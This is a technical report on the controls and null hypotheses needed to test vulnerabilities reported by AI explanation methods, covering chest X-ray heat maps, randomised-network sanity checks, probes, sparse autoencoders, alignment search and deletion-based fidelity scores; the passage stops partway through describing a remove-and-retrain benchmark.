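# Controls and null hypotheses for testing vulnerabilities reported by explanation methods

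## Claimed vulnerabilities and the comparisons they need

Explanation methods report which inputs, features or internal parts of an AI model are responsible for its behaviour. People use them to understand data, to build trust in a model and, very often, to find its weaknesses. But many of these methods return a plausible answer for any model, including one with nothing wrong. A reported weakness therefore counts as evidence only when compared with what the same method would have reported if the weakness were absent. Researchers make this comparison using controls, which are cases they build or choose for the purpose. They also state the null hypothesis, the alternative that the test has to rule out.

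In practice the comparison is often missing. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Just over half wanted explanations to help debug models, yet 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Another question found that 23.5% had either not evaluated whether an explanation matched the model or had assumed that it did.

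### A heat map on a chest X-ray

John Zech's 2018 post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* presents heat maps from a network trained to find disease in chest X-rays. Each heat map divides the X-ray into a 7 by 7 grid and colours each square by ln(p/p₀), where p is the probability of disease based on that square and p₀ is the average rate of the disease in the dataset. On one scan, which the network ranked at the 88th percentile for pneumonia risk, the suspicious patch in the upper right lung counted against pneumonia. The features that counted towards pneumonia included the word PORTABLE, printed in one corner, and the marker technicians place beside the patient to show left and right.

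*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives good reason to suspect that its network diagnoses from the hospital's tags, but the evidence is circumstantial. The study pooled X-rays from two hospital systems. In one, 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and in the other, 1.2%. Sorting the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A network trained on the pooled images scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third. Recognising the hospital could therefore have improved a network's score considerably. The paper's heat maps highlight a metal token in the corner of the image, but they come from a separate network trained to name the hospital, which would be expected to use the token whether or not the pneumonia network does.

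At least three other things could produce the same picture.

The heat map method may pick out bright, sharp-edged objects in any image. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Feature salience*, using photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so that it partly predicted the label. They trained a second group with the watermark on half of each, and a third without it. The first group did learn to use the watermark, since its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer informative. Yet five attribution methods gave the watermark about twice the average importance in every group, including the one trained without it. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67% of the variation in that score, while whether the watermark had been informative in training,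 rather than merely common, explained 2 to 3%. A plain edge detector, which does not use the network, gave similar results. Zech's heat map method was not among the five, so these results show only that it might have highlighted edges in the X-ray.

Selection could also explain the result. An analyst who goes through hundreds of heat maps will find a few that highlight a tag, regardless of how the network works, and those few make the best illustrations. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and Leavitt warned that researchers cherry-pick such examples without meaning to, and that evocative pictures make people feel they understand, whether or not the pictures are accurate. Zech's post shows a handful of scans and gives no rule for choosing them.

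Finally, the network may respond to the tag without any harm to its diagnoses. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found an attention head (a small component that weighs parts of an image against each other) that fixed on corner text in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they removed the head from a classifier trained for diagnosis, the diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images where the head fixed on the corner and in 5.2% of the others. They suggest that other components carry the same information, so removing one makes no difference. But when they also removed two more suspect heads, the figures were 9.8% and 11.7%, which is also what one would see if the classifier didn't use the text. The head already fixed on corners in a network trained on ordinary photographs, before any training on X-rays, so a link between hospital text and disease cannot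 have caused it to do so.

### Terms and kinds of method

In this report, a vulnerability is a property of a model that makes it fail under conditions that can occur or that someone can bring about. Examples include reliance on an irrelevant cue, a backdoor (a trigger planted in training that switches on unwanted behaviour), and a hidden behaviour that ordinary testing does not reveal. The claimed region is the part of the input, data, parameters or internal activity that an explanation method identifies as the location of the vulnerability. In this example, it is the squares over the tag. An artefact is a reported finding that comes from the method or analysis rather than the model.

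The words about failure matter in this definition. Doctors in every hospital order portable X-rays for patients too sick to leave their beds, so Zech's post points out that a network that relies on the word PORTABLE may stay accurate at other hospitals. It would still be of little use to a doctor, who ordered the scan to find out what is in the lungs. Whether this reliance is a vulnerability depends on what the network is for.

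Five kinds of explanation method come up repeatedly in this field:

- Attribution maps score each part of an input by its influence on the output. Some follow the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when a pixel changes slightly; others cover parts of the input and record what happens. About 70% of the people whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed used attribution of some sort.
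- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict some property of the input, such as whether a film review is favourable. High accuracy means that the information is present in the activity. It does not mean that the model uses it.
- A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large learned list. The features arrive without names. Researchers label each one by looking at the examples on which it is most active, or by finding the word that turns up unusually often when it is.
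- Internal directions treat the activity at one point in the model as a position in a space with many dimensions. The difference between the average positions for two sets of prompts, say honest and deceptive ones, gives a direction. Researchers can measure how far new activity lies along it, or add it to the activity and watch what the model does.
- Verbalising tools are language models that take in another model's internal activity and describe it, or answer questions about it, in ordinary sentences. The sentences are fluent whether or not they are right.

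### Four claims inside one finding

The statement "The network diagnoses pneumonia from the hospital tag" contains four claims, each of which can be false in its own way.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern comes from what the model learned | The method returns the same pattern for a model that has learned nothing relevant | A null model: the same design with random weights, or with training that lacks the cue |
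| The explanation predicts the model's behaviour | A random explanation predicts it just as well | Random explanations of the same size and form, scored in the same way |
| Changing the claimed region changes behaviour | Changing a comparable region changes behaviour just as much | A matched region, chosen without the explanation |
| The change is a failure that matters outside the test | Away from the test, the model does no worse where the explanation points to trouble | New data and a measurement that played no part in the finding, such as errors at another hospital |

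Evidence for one row does not necessarily support the next. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and examined 303,768 decisions by each, there and at sites in California and Hanoi. The heat maps did reflect learning, since resetting the networks' final layer to random values produced maps that barely resembled the originals (average rank correlations of 0.03 and −0.13).

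The team next tested whether the maps could expose wrong decisions. For each decision, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest. This follows the rule of thumb a doctor would most likely apply by eye, which is to distrust the output if the highlights lie elsewhere. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the model's own confidence produced no useful gain at any hospital, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 in AUC. For one of the two networks, it made the detector worse in Hanoi. After accounting for confidence, more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi. Some other summary of the maps might do better.

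The table has no separate row for the remaining possibility from the X-ray case, that the analyst kept the best picture out of many, because this kind of selection can produce a false success in any row. An analyst who searches enough regions will find one that beats a single matched region, just as an analyst who searches enough heat maps will find one that highlights the tag.

### Negative, positive and matched controls

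A negative control is a test case known to lack the vulnerability, on which the method should report nothing. A positive control is known to contain the effect, and shows that the test can detect it. From many such cases come two rates. Sensitivity is the share of flawed models that the method flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Divide one by the other and the result is the weight of a positive report:

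Λ = Pr(report | flaw) / Pr(report | no flaw)

Suppose a heat map highlights the tag in 90% of the networks that depend on it and in 10% of those that do not. The likelihood ratio Λ is then 9, so a highlighted tag multiplies the odds of a real dependence by nine. If the second rate is 85% instead, Λ is about 1.06 and a highlighted tag provides almost no evidence of dependence, even though the sensitivity is still 90%. Papers that show only successes on flawed models omit the second rate, which is needed to calculate Λ.

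*Phantom Evidence* (2026) discusses how to measure the false alarm rate in AI-assisted science generally. In that paper, a good negative control matches everything that could drive the result except the thing claimed, and it goes through the whole analysis, including the selection rules. An analyst who picks the most striking of a hundred heat maps from the suspect network must also pick the most striking of a hundred from a clean one. Comparing the chosen map with an average one from the clean network would make the false alarm rate look lower than it is.

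Almost any disturbance to a model changes its output somewhat, so some change is expected after removing the claimed region. A matched control therefore needs a comparison region equal to the claimed one in size, activity or strength of change. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), for instance, the random sets have as many features as the labelled set and the same spread over the model's layers, and differ from it only in their connection to the concept.

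*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) applies all three controls to sparse autoencoder features from two small language models. Its test accepted a label if a particular next word occurred with the feature's activity at more than four times the word's base rate. The negative controls were 16 empty features, such as random directions and scrambled copies of real features. The test rejected all 16, which seems to support the labels.

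They then took the 150 most strongly labelled features from each of four model layers and removed them one at a time, to see whether the model got worse at predicting the labelled word in particular. Of the 405 features with enough data, 45% passed this test, compared with 0.5% of matched features that had similar activity but a different label. The labels clearly carry information, but more than half of them failed the test.

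The positive controls determine whether those failures count against the labels. They were directions computed so that removing them should affect the labelled word. In the smaller model, the removal test detected 90% of them, so the 40% pass rate for real features there deserves some trust. In the larger model, removing the positive controls often moved the prediction the wrong way, so a failure there could just as easily come from a flaw in the test as from a wrong label.

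No single control tests every alternative explanation. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), on models of brain recordings, assigns each control to one alternative explanation and treats a claim that fails an earlier check as failed even if it passes later controls.

### The dead salmon and four ways to go wrong

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) ran the best-known negative control in brain imaging, reported in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then ran a standard analysis, which tests every voxel (a small cube of the scanned volume) for a difference between photographs and rest. At a threshold of one in a thousand, 16 of 8,064 voxels were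 significant, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. About eight would be expected by chance. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxels were significant, even at a very lenient threshold. Omitting this correction was common at the time. Of the 260 brain-imaging studies of the relevant type that they counted in the journal *NeuroImage* for 2008, about a quarter had reported results without it.

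*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the analogy to neural networks. It uses "dead salmon" narrowly, for a full analysis that returns an explanation even though the system is known to contain no relevant mechanism. Researchers have reported such results for attribution maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and even methods that intervene on the network. A standard statistical correction removes the false result in the original salmon study, but some explanations of neural networks are harder to rule out. They beat chance by a wide margin yet do no better than explanations the same method produces for a network with random weights, so only a comparison with such networks exposes them.

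The paper separates four failure modes that people tend to lump together as "fragility". It treats an explanation e as a simplified model of the network, which has to answer questions q about it, such as what happens to the diagnosis if someone blanks out the corner of the image. The quality of the explanation is its average error over those questions:

L(e) = average over q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives)

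where D measures how far apart the two answers are. Estimation error arises because researchers have limited data: with another sample or another random seed, the method would have settled on a different explanation. The salmon belongs here, and so does the hand-picked heat map. Misspecification means that even the lowest attainable L is high. A heat map has one number per square, so if a network responds to the tag only in combination with a certain lung texture, no heat map can describe it well.

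Measuring one thing and claiming another is a separate fault that better statistics will not fix. In the paper's example, a probe measures whether a concept can be read from a network's activity, and researchers present the result as proof that the network computes the concept. Citing the highlighted metal token from the hospital-naming network as evidence about the pneumonia network is the same mistake. Null models expose many of these mismatches because they show how large the measured quantity is when the claim is false.

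Non-identifiability, which the paper treats as the deepest of these problems, means that several incompatible explanations reach the same lowest L. In the X-ray network that names the hospital, an average of 36 of the 49 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. An explanation based on the token fits, and so does one based on the edge of the frame or a patch of shoulder. More X-rays of the same kind do not help, because the explanations agree on all of them. Telling the explanations apart takes a different test, usually an intervention that changes only the token.

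## Running the method on randomised models

The simplest null model is a network with the same architecture but random weights in place of the trained ones. Researchers repeat the entire analysis on it, including any step where they pick the best layer or the clearest picture. The null hypothesis is that the network with random weights would produce an equally good explanation.

### Five null models

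Full randomisation is only one option. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several null models, and each of them destroys something different.

| Null model | What it destroys | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights randomised | Everything the network learned | Does the finding depend on training at all? |
| One block re-initialised | What one block of layers learned | Does the finding depend on that block? |
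| Representation rotated | The role of individual neurons, while distances and angles stay the same | Is the finding specific to those neurons? |
| Labels shuffled | The link between inputs and labels | Does the finding depend on that link? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network learned later in training | Did the finding appear together with the ability it is meant to explain? |

Most of these controls need no retraining, and some take no more computation than a single run of the network. What they test depends on which layers are randomised. In a language model, the first layer is a table of embeddings, which turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers. Randomising the whole network, including this table, tests whether training contributed anything. Keeping the trained table and randomising the rest tests only whether the later layers add to the information already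 in the embeddings.

Random rotation can test the claim that single neurons represent concepts. If the claim is true, the rotated axes should look less meaningful than the neurons. But an ordinary linear probe performs equally well before and after rotation, so this null model cannot test whether a probe can read a concept from the network.

Shuffling labels can mean two things. Researchers can keep the same network and shuffle the labels they use to fit a probe, which is a standard permutation test of whether the probe found more than noise. Or they can shuffle the labels in the training data and train a new network, which then memorises its examples without learning any real relationship between inputs and labels.

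### The test step by step

The same paper turns the comparison into a statistical test:

1. Choose a statistic T that measures how good an explanation is. For a probe this could be accuracy. For a heat map it could be the correlation between the scores and what happens when someone changes those parts of the input.
2. Run the method on the trained network and record T.
3. Build B null models with different random seeds, run the whole method on each, and record T every time.
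4. Compute

p = (1 + number of null values at least as large as T) / (B + 1)

where T is now the value from the trained network.

The test needs the added 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the trained network is in effect one more random draw. The B + 1 values are then interchangeable, so the trained network's value is equally likely to take any rank among them. Its chance of ranking first is 1/(B + 1), which is what the formula gives when no null value reaches the trained network's value. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that adding 1 amounts to counting the real result among the draws.

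Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, worked out what happens without this correction. If researchers divide the count by B, the false positive rate at a threshold α becomes (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, that is 2/21, or about 9.5%, nearly twice the intended rate. The uncorrected p-value can also be exactly zero. In their example, 30,000 genes are each tested with 1,000 shuffles. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect, and those p-values would stay at zero after any correction for multiple testing. Someone testing thousands of learned features in a language model would have the same problem.

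With B draws, the smallest p-value the test can return is 1/(B + 1). This is exactly 0.05 for 19 draws, 0.048 for 20 and 0.0099 for 100. A result below 0.05 therefore needs at least 20 draws, and with only 20, a single null model that matches the trained one raises p to 0.095. The guarantee against false positives holds for any number of draws, but a test with few draws will miss real effects.

### What happens to probing results

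*The Dead Salmons* begins with a deliberately bad analysis of BERT, a widely used language model, with all its weights randomised. The analysis averaged the network's activity over each of 300 sentences from film reviews, then correlated the main axes of variation in each layer with whether the review was favourable. Some correlations were significant at the 0.05 level. A simple probe also predicted sentiment with some success.

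As with the salmon, correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss. A random network still responds differently to different words, so it responds differently to reviews that contain "awful" and reviews that contain "wonderful". The random layers therefore preserve some information about sentiment, which a probe can detect.

An appendix to the paper applies the full test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

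With 1,000 sentences, sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomised networks. The later layers showed a rising trend relative to the randomised networks, so the result does not prove that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. However, comparing a probe with random guessing badly overstates the evidence of learning.

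The second task was to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb. Only the middle layers still beat the null models, and by a much smaller margin than they beat always guessing the most common label. According to the paper, this does not mean that the other layers lack grammatical information. Much of that information is already in the word embeddings, so a random network passes it along too, and the test measures only how much the trained layers add.

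The third task used Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The null models kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later blocks. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random blocks lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained blocks raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. The finding about geography therefore survives this control, though the embeddings already contained much of the location information that the probes found.

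The same problem could affect a probe used to find a vulnerability. The probe may separate honest from deceptive prompts by differences in vocabulary that any network's activations would preserve, and comparing its accuracy with chance would not reveal this.

### The 2018 sanity checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), the best-known use of randomised networks, tested a range of attribution methods that produce heat maps for image classifiers. One test randomised the weights block by block, from the output layer downwards, until nothing learned remained. Another randomised a single layer at a time. A third trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised the labels of more than 95% of the training images, although they could only guess on new ones.

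Heat maps from the plain gradient changed substantially, and so did those from GradCAM, which produces a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation follows the gradient back through the network but sets negative values to zero on the way, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the maps from GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation together, also failed the test.

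Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results. Both multiply a gradient by the input image, and the outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after the team had randomised several blocks. But the sign of each pixel's score, which shows whether the pixel counted for or against the answer, became essentially random almost at once. The maps would have looked little changed to a person, while a correlation that took the sign into account fell to about zero.

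Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods failing these tests cannot help debug a model. This is reasonable if the tests measure dependence on the model, but three later papers disputed whether they do.

### The dispute over the verdict

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of task. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the digit is the only object in each picture, so a trained network should respond to it and a random network probably will too. The two networks' heat maps will then look alike even if the method reports on both correctly. The task confounds the comparison because it influences both the trained model and the images on which researchers test the method.

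Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks where the right answer lies in only part of the image. In one, each image showed a digit beside a shape, and the network had to identify only the digit or only the shape. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the one from a particular group of classes determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed the test. The plain gradient also passed. The evidence consists mainly of example maps, but a single clear case is enough to show that the method can depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that if both methods pass, the test may be too weak to help choose between them.

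Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined why Guided Backpropagation did badly in the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient methods in a test that blurred the highlighted regions and measured how much the prediction fell. They found two causes.

The first is the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps partly with the structural similarity index, a common measure of how alike two images are. One of its factors depends on the covariance between the maps and is close to zero when the maps are unrelated noise. A method that returned random noise would therefore get a nearly perfect score for sensitivity to the model. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so the measure is biased towards gradient maps.

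The other cause is the order of randomisation. If researchers randomise only the top of a network, the lower layers still respond strongly to some parts of the image and not to others, such as the flat surface of a lake. A faithful map should therefore still show the lake as irrelevant. Binder and colleagues proved that strongly active channels will usually still dominate the output when the weights above them are random. By their formula, if one set of channels is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, the weaker set has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. Networks with skip connections, which copy activity past a layer unchanged, preserve even more of the lower layers' activity. Randomising one late layer of such a network left its outputs strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful explanation should not have changed much either.

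They advise using the test only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation affects the explanation, and never to rank methods that pass. They acknowledge that the blurring test has its own weakness, because a partly blurred photograph is not a natural input.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that noise no longer earns credit. The other drops the comparison between maps altogether. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

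q = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

where ξ is the entropy of the map's values, a measure of how evenly they spread over their range. A positive q means that the map lost structure along with the network.

The repaired tests produced different rankings. Averaging worsened the results of the gradient methods most, and the entropy version ranked Guided Backpropagation above them, reversing the 2018 result. But the repairs improved the test only modestly. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, the entropy version averaged about 0.65 across 16 settings, compared with 0.61 for the original test. In some settings it ranked a map of random numbers above real methods, though by small margins.

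Hedström and colleagues also report that every method they tested changed to some degree under randomisation, and so passes the yes-or-no check. This check is very easy to pass unless researchers decide in advance how much change to require. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining graph-based models of the Earth's weather and climate, addresses this by giving the similarity score a reference point. It randomises all the weights at once, so no order has to be chosen, and repeats this with five different seeds. It then compares the random networks' explanations with one another as well as with the trained network's. For integrated gradients, the trained network's maps resembled the random networks' maps less than those maps resembled each other. The tool also compares each explanation with the raw input, which would expose a method that merely reproduces the input.

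The test has no standard version. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists randomising the whole model, randomising single layers, and working through the layers in either direction as common choices. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) ran the test from the top, from the bottom and one layer at a time, and found low correlations all three times. When results agree like this, they at least rule out the order of randomisation as the reason a method passed.

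### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heat maps are prone to artefacts because the input image can show through. Features learned by a sparse autoencoder might be less prone to them, since the autoencoder has to find its features in the network's internal activity. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

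They trained autoencoders on the trained models and on three random variants. The first was the model before training. The second replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, which keeps the overall scale of the weights. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings. They also built a negative control in which each word received fresh random numbers every time it occurred, so no feature could correspond to anything in the text.

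To score a feature, a language model reads passages where the feature is active and writes a description. It then sees passages with some words marked and uses the description to judge whether the right words are marked. The comparison used 100 features from each autoencoder. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised variants overlapped across the layers, while the negative control stayed near chance. The score can therefore detect a complete absence of structure, but it cannot distinguish learned structure from structure already in the text. In the smallest models, the randomised variants scored lower than the trained ones, and earlier work on one-layer models also found a clear gap, so the problem seems to grow with model size.

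Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different words, and found that the features themselves differed between the trained model and the random variants. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the random variants, features tended to respond to one word or a few, however deep the layer. A feature that responds only to the word "hospital" is easy to describe accurately, so it gets a high score even if the network has learned nothing about hospitals.

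Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, made a similar comparison on one layer of Pythia-1B, before and after training. They used several measures, and the choice of measure mattered a great deal:

- Automatic descriptions scored only slightly higher on the trained model. Their scoring procedure differed from Heap and colleagues' main one, which may account for some of the difference between the studies.
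- Features from the trained model did much better at picking out known concepts, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Probes on the raw activity, without an autoencoder, reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one.
- The trained model also won clearly on removing a misleading cue. This measure starts with a classifier trained on biographies where, for example, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. Researchers delete the features linked to gender and see whether the classifier gets better at telling the professions apart.
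- One measure favoured the random model. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features linked to one category and checks that only the probe for that category gets worse.

Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading much into the last result, because the random model's probes start from a lower accuracy and the measure was designed to compare autoencoders on the same model. This is fair, but probes that start lower also have less accuracy to lose, so the lower start does not obviously explain a higher score. The score may be higher because features tied to single words are easy to separate by category.

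Measures that rely on known concepts are more useful for finding vulnerabilities, and they mostly do separate trained models from random ones. But a random model already reaches 84%, so a result of 85% would be almost worthless here, however impressive it looked compared with chance. A related control, which freezes random parts of the autoencoder and leaves the model unchanged, casts further doubt on these scores.

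### Alignment search on random networks

Randomised models are a useful control even for methods that change a network's internal activity and observe the effect. Distributed alignment search is one such method. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm that the network might be following. The method then searches for a rotation of the network's activity in which separate parts correspond to the algorithm's variables. To test a candidate rotation, it copies the part for one variable from the run on one input into the run on another, then checks whether the network's output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. The score is the share of swaps for which the outputs match.

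A search over many rotations could succeed by luck. The blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* tests this on a prominent result that a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another handles negation as a separate variable. The search scored between 0.87 and 0.95 on the trained network over three seeds. It scored between 0.36 and 0.39 on a fully random network, depending on how large a part of the activity it could swap. Randomising the network in stages from the top down lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.68 once the top layer of BERT was random, and to 0.55 once the layer under study was random too.

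The post also tested wrong hypotheses on the trained network. The score was 0.507 with shuffled predictions and 0.503 with two meaningless variables. These controls matter because a flexible enough search might have fitted any hypothesis to a trained network.

These results are encouraging but leave some gaps. The random comparison used one network, and by the formula above a single draw can never give a p-value below 0.5. The difference is so large that more draws would probably not change the verdict, but they would take little compute. The random network also scored well below the nominal chance level of 0.50, which shows why the null value should be measured rather than assumed. The post tried only obviously wrong hypotheses, and a plausible but false algorithm would be a harder test.

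The result also does not extend to every network or every form of the search. According to the post, the method's developers found that a random network's score rose to 0.64 when its hidden layer was 256 times as wide as its input. *The Dead Salmons* cites work by Sutter and colleagues (2025) in which methods of this family produce explanations for random networks in general. It also notes that a sufficiently flexible search can score highly even if the network does not implement the proposed algorithm. BERT passed the check with a search restricted to rotations, so anyone using a more flexible search would need to repeat it.

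### A low bar

*The Dead Salmons* itself calls the removal of such artefacts a low bar. Nobody deploys a network with random weights, and almost any trained network differs from one in many ways. Binder and colleagues similarly object that partly randomised networks don't correspond to any realistic use of a model.

If a finding is stronger in a trained network than in a randomised one, training contributed something to it, but that contribution may be harmless. A chest X-ray network that diagnoses from the lungs and one that diagnoses from the hospital tag have both learned a great deal, and a sound explanation method should distinguish either from a random network. Chapagai and colleagues found that heat maps changed almost completely when they reset the network's final layer, but the maps still gave no useful help in finding wrong diagnoses.

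The p-value from this test estimates how often the method would return an explanation this good for a network that has learned nothing. It cannot be used as the false alarm rate, which has to be estimated on trained networks known to be clean.

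## Fidelity scores and random explanations

A heat map can depend on what a network has learned and still misrepresent it. Researchers therefore test an explanation's fidelity, which is how well it predicts what the network does. The null hypothesis is that an explanation with random content would predict the network's behaviour just as well.

The quickest check is to delete the part of the input that the explanation highlights, or keep only that part, and record how the output changes. A slower check is to also delete the highlighted part of every training example and train a new network on what remains. Researchers can also turn the explanation into a predictor and compare its predictions with the network's.

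### A deletion score worked by hand

To compute a deletion score, researchers sort the regions of an image from most to least important according to the heat map. They delete the regions in that order, run the network after each deletion and add up the outputs:

Deletion(x, u) = Σᵢ f(Π(x, u₁, …, uᵢ)), for i from 1 to d

Here x is the image, u₁ to u_d are its regions in order of claimed importance, and f is the network's output. Π replaces the listed regions with some fill-in value, since a network cannot process an image with missing regions. A low score is good, because the output should drop sharply early on if the map ranks the regions that matter first. The insertion score instead starts from an image made entirely of fill-in and restores the most important regions first, so a fast rise in the output gives a better score.

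Suppose a toy network scores X-rays for pneumonia from the brightness of three regions, on a scale from 0 (black) to 10 (white):

score = 2 × tag + lung + shoulder

In one image, the tag has brightness 6, the lung 9 and the shoulder 6, so the score is 27. Painting the tag black lowers the score to 15, then painting the lung black lowers it to 6, and painting the shoulder black lowers it to 0. A heat map that ranks the regions in this order gets a deletion score of 15 + 6 + 0 = 21.

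| Order of deletion | Black fill-in (0) | Grey fill-in (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, lung, shoulder | 15 + 6 + 0 = 21 | 25 + 21 + 20 = 66 |
| Lung, tag, shoulder | 18 + 6 + 0 = 24 | 23 + 21 + 20 = 64 |
| Average of all six orders | 27 | 67 |

The map that ranks the tag first scores better when deleted regions are filled with black, but the map that ranks the lung first scores better when they are filled with grey, although the network and the image are the same. Neither fill is the correct one, since deleting a region compares its original content with whatever replaces it. Black differs from the tag by 6 units of brightness, while grey differs by only 1.

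### Fill-in values and unnatural images

The same thing happens in real networks. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using fill-ins such as zero, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods by deletion score changed so much with the fill-in that someone could choose a fill-in to favour a particular method.

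Picard and colleagues also worked out which methods get the best possible deletion score on a linear model like the toy network. With a fill-in of zero, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients tie for best with two methods that cover up parts of the image. If the fill-in instead adds random noise to the pixels, the calculation depends only on the model's weights and not on the image's brightness. They conclude that the plain gradient then comes first. But their noise is positive on average, so by their own formula the best order would be the reverse of the gradient's. Either way, the best method depends on the fill-in.

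A second problem is that a photograph with a grey patch in it is unlike anything in the training data. The output may fall because the patch hid something important, or because the network handles unfamiliar images badly. Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar an image was by the distance between the network's internal activity on it and its activity on the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far from the training data. The ranking by insertion was fairly stable across fill-ins, but Picard and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar starting image, which favours whichever method makes the image resemble the training data soonest. Most of the deletion score comes earlier, while the image still looks fairly natural.

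Fill-ins that removed more information also made the images stranger, and none of the standard ones avoided this trade-off. Using an image generator to paint in something plausible does not solve it. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A generator will probably replace the snow with more snow, so the cue remains. Their alternative is to compute, for each network, an image that produces no activity just before the output layer, and use that as the fill-in. This achieved a better compromise than the standard fill-ins but did not remove the trade-off.

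### Scoring random explanations

Deleting any part of an image damages it, so researchers need to know how far the output would have fallen with a random explanation. They randomise the content of the real explanation, keeping its size and form, and score the result on the same images with the same fill-in. After repeating this many times, they can compute a p-value with the formula used for random networks.

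A random explanation for a heat map on a 7 by 7 grid could be the same 49 values shuffled among the squares. Blanking a twentieth of the pixels at scattered points does different damage from blanking one solid patch of the same area, so a map that highlights a patch should be compared with random patches. The test also needs enough possible explanations to draw from. The toy network has only six orders of deletion, so even the best order gets a p-value of one in six.

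The random explanation disturbs the image about as much as the real one does, so comparing their scores cancels much of the effect of strange inputs. But a heat map can still outscore a random explanation easily. Most photographs have one main object, and any map that covers the object will score higher than a random one, including a map from a plain edge detector like the one in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment. To support a claim that a map reflects the network, the map therefore needs to outscore an edge detector's map too.

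### Retraining without the highlighted pixels

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) used both of these controls in what became a standard test. The paper's network classified ordinary photographs with 76.68% accuracy. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour reduced accuracy to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore happened because the altered images were unlike those the first network was trained on, not because information was missing.

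Their benchmark, remove and retrain, builds on this. For each attribution method, the team deleted the pixels it ranked highest from every training and test image, then trained five networks from scratch and measured their accuracy. A good method should make accuracy fall quickly. They tested 18 methods on three sets of photographs, deleting up to 90% of the pixels.

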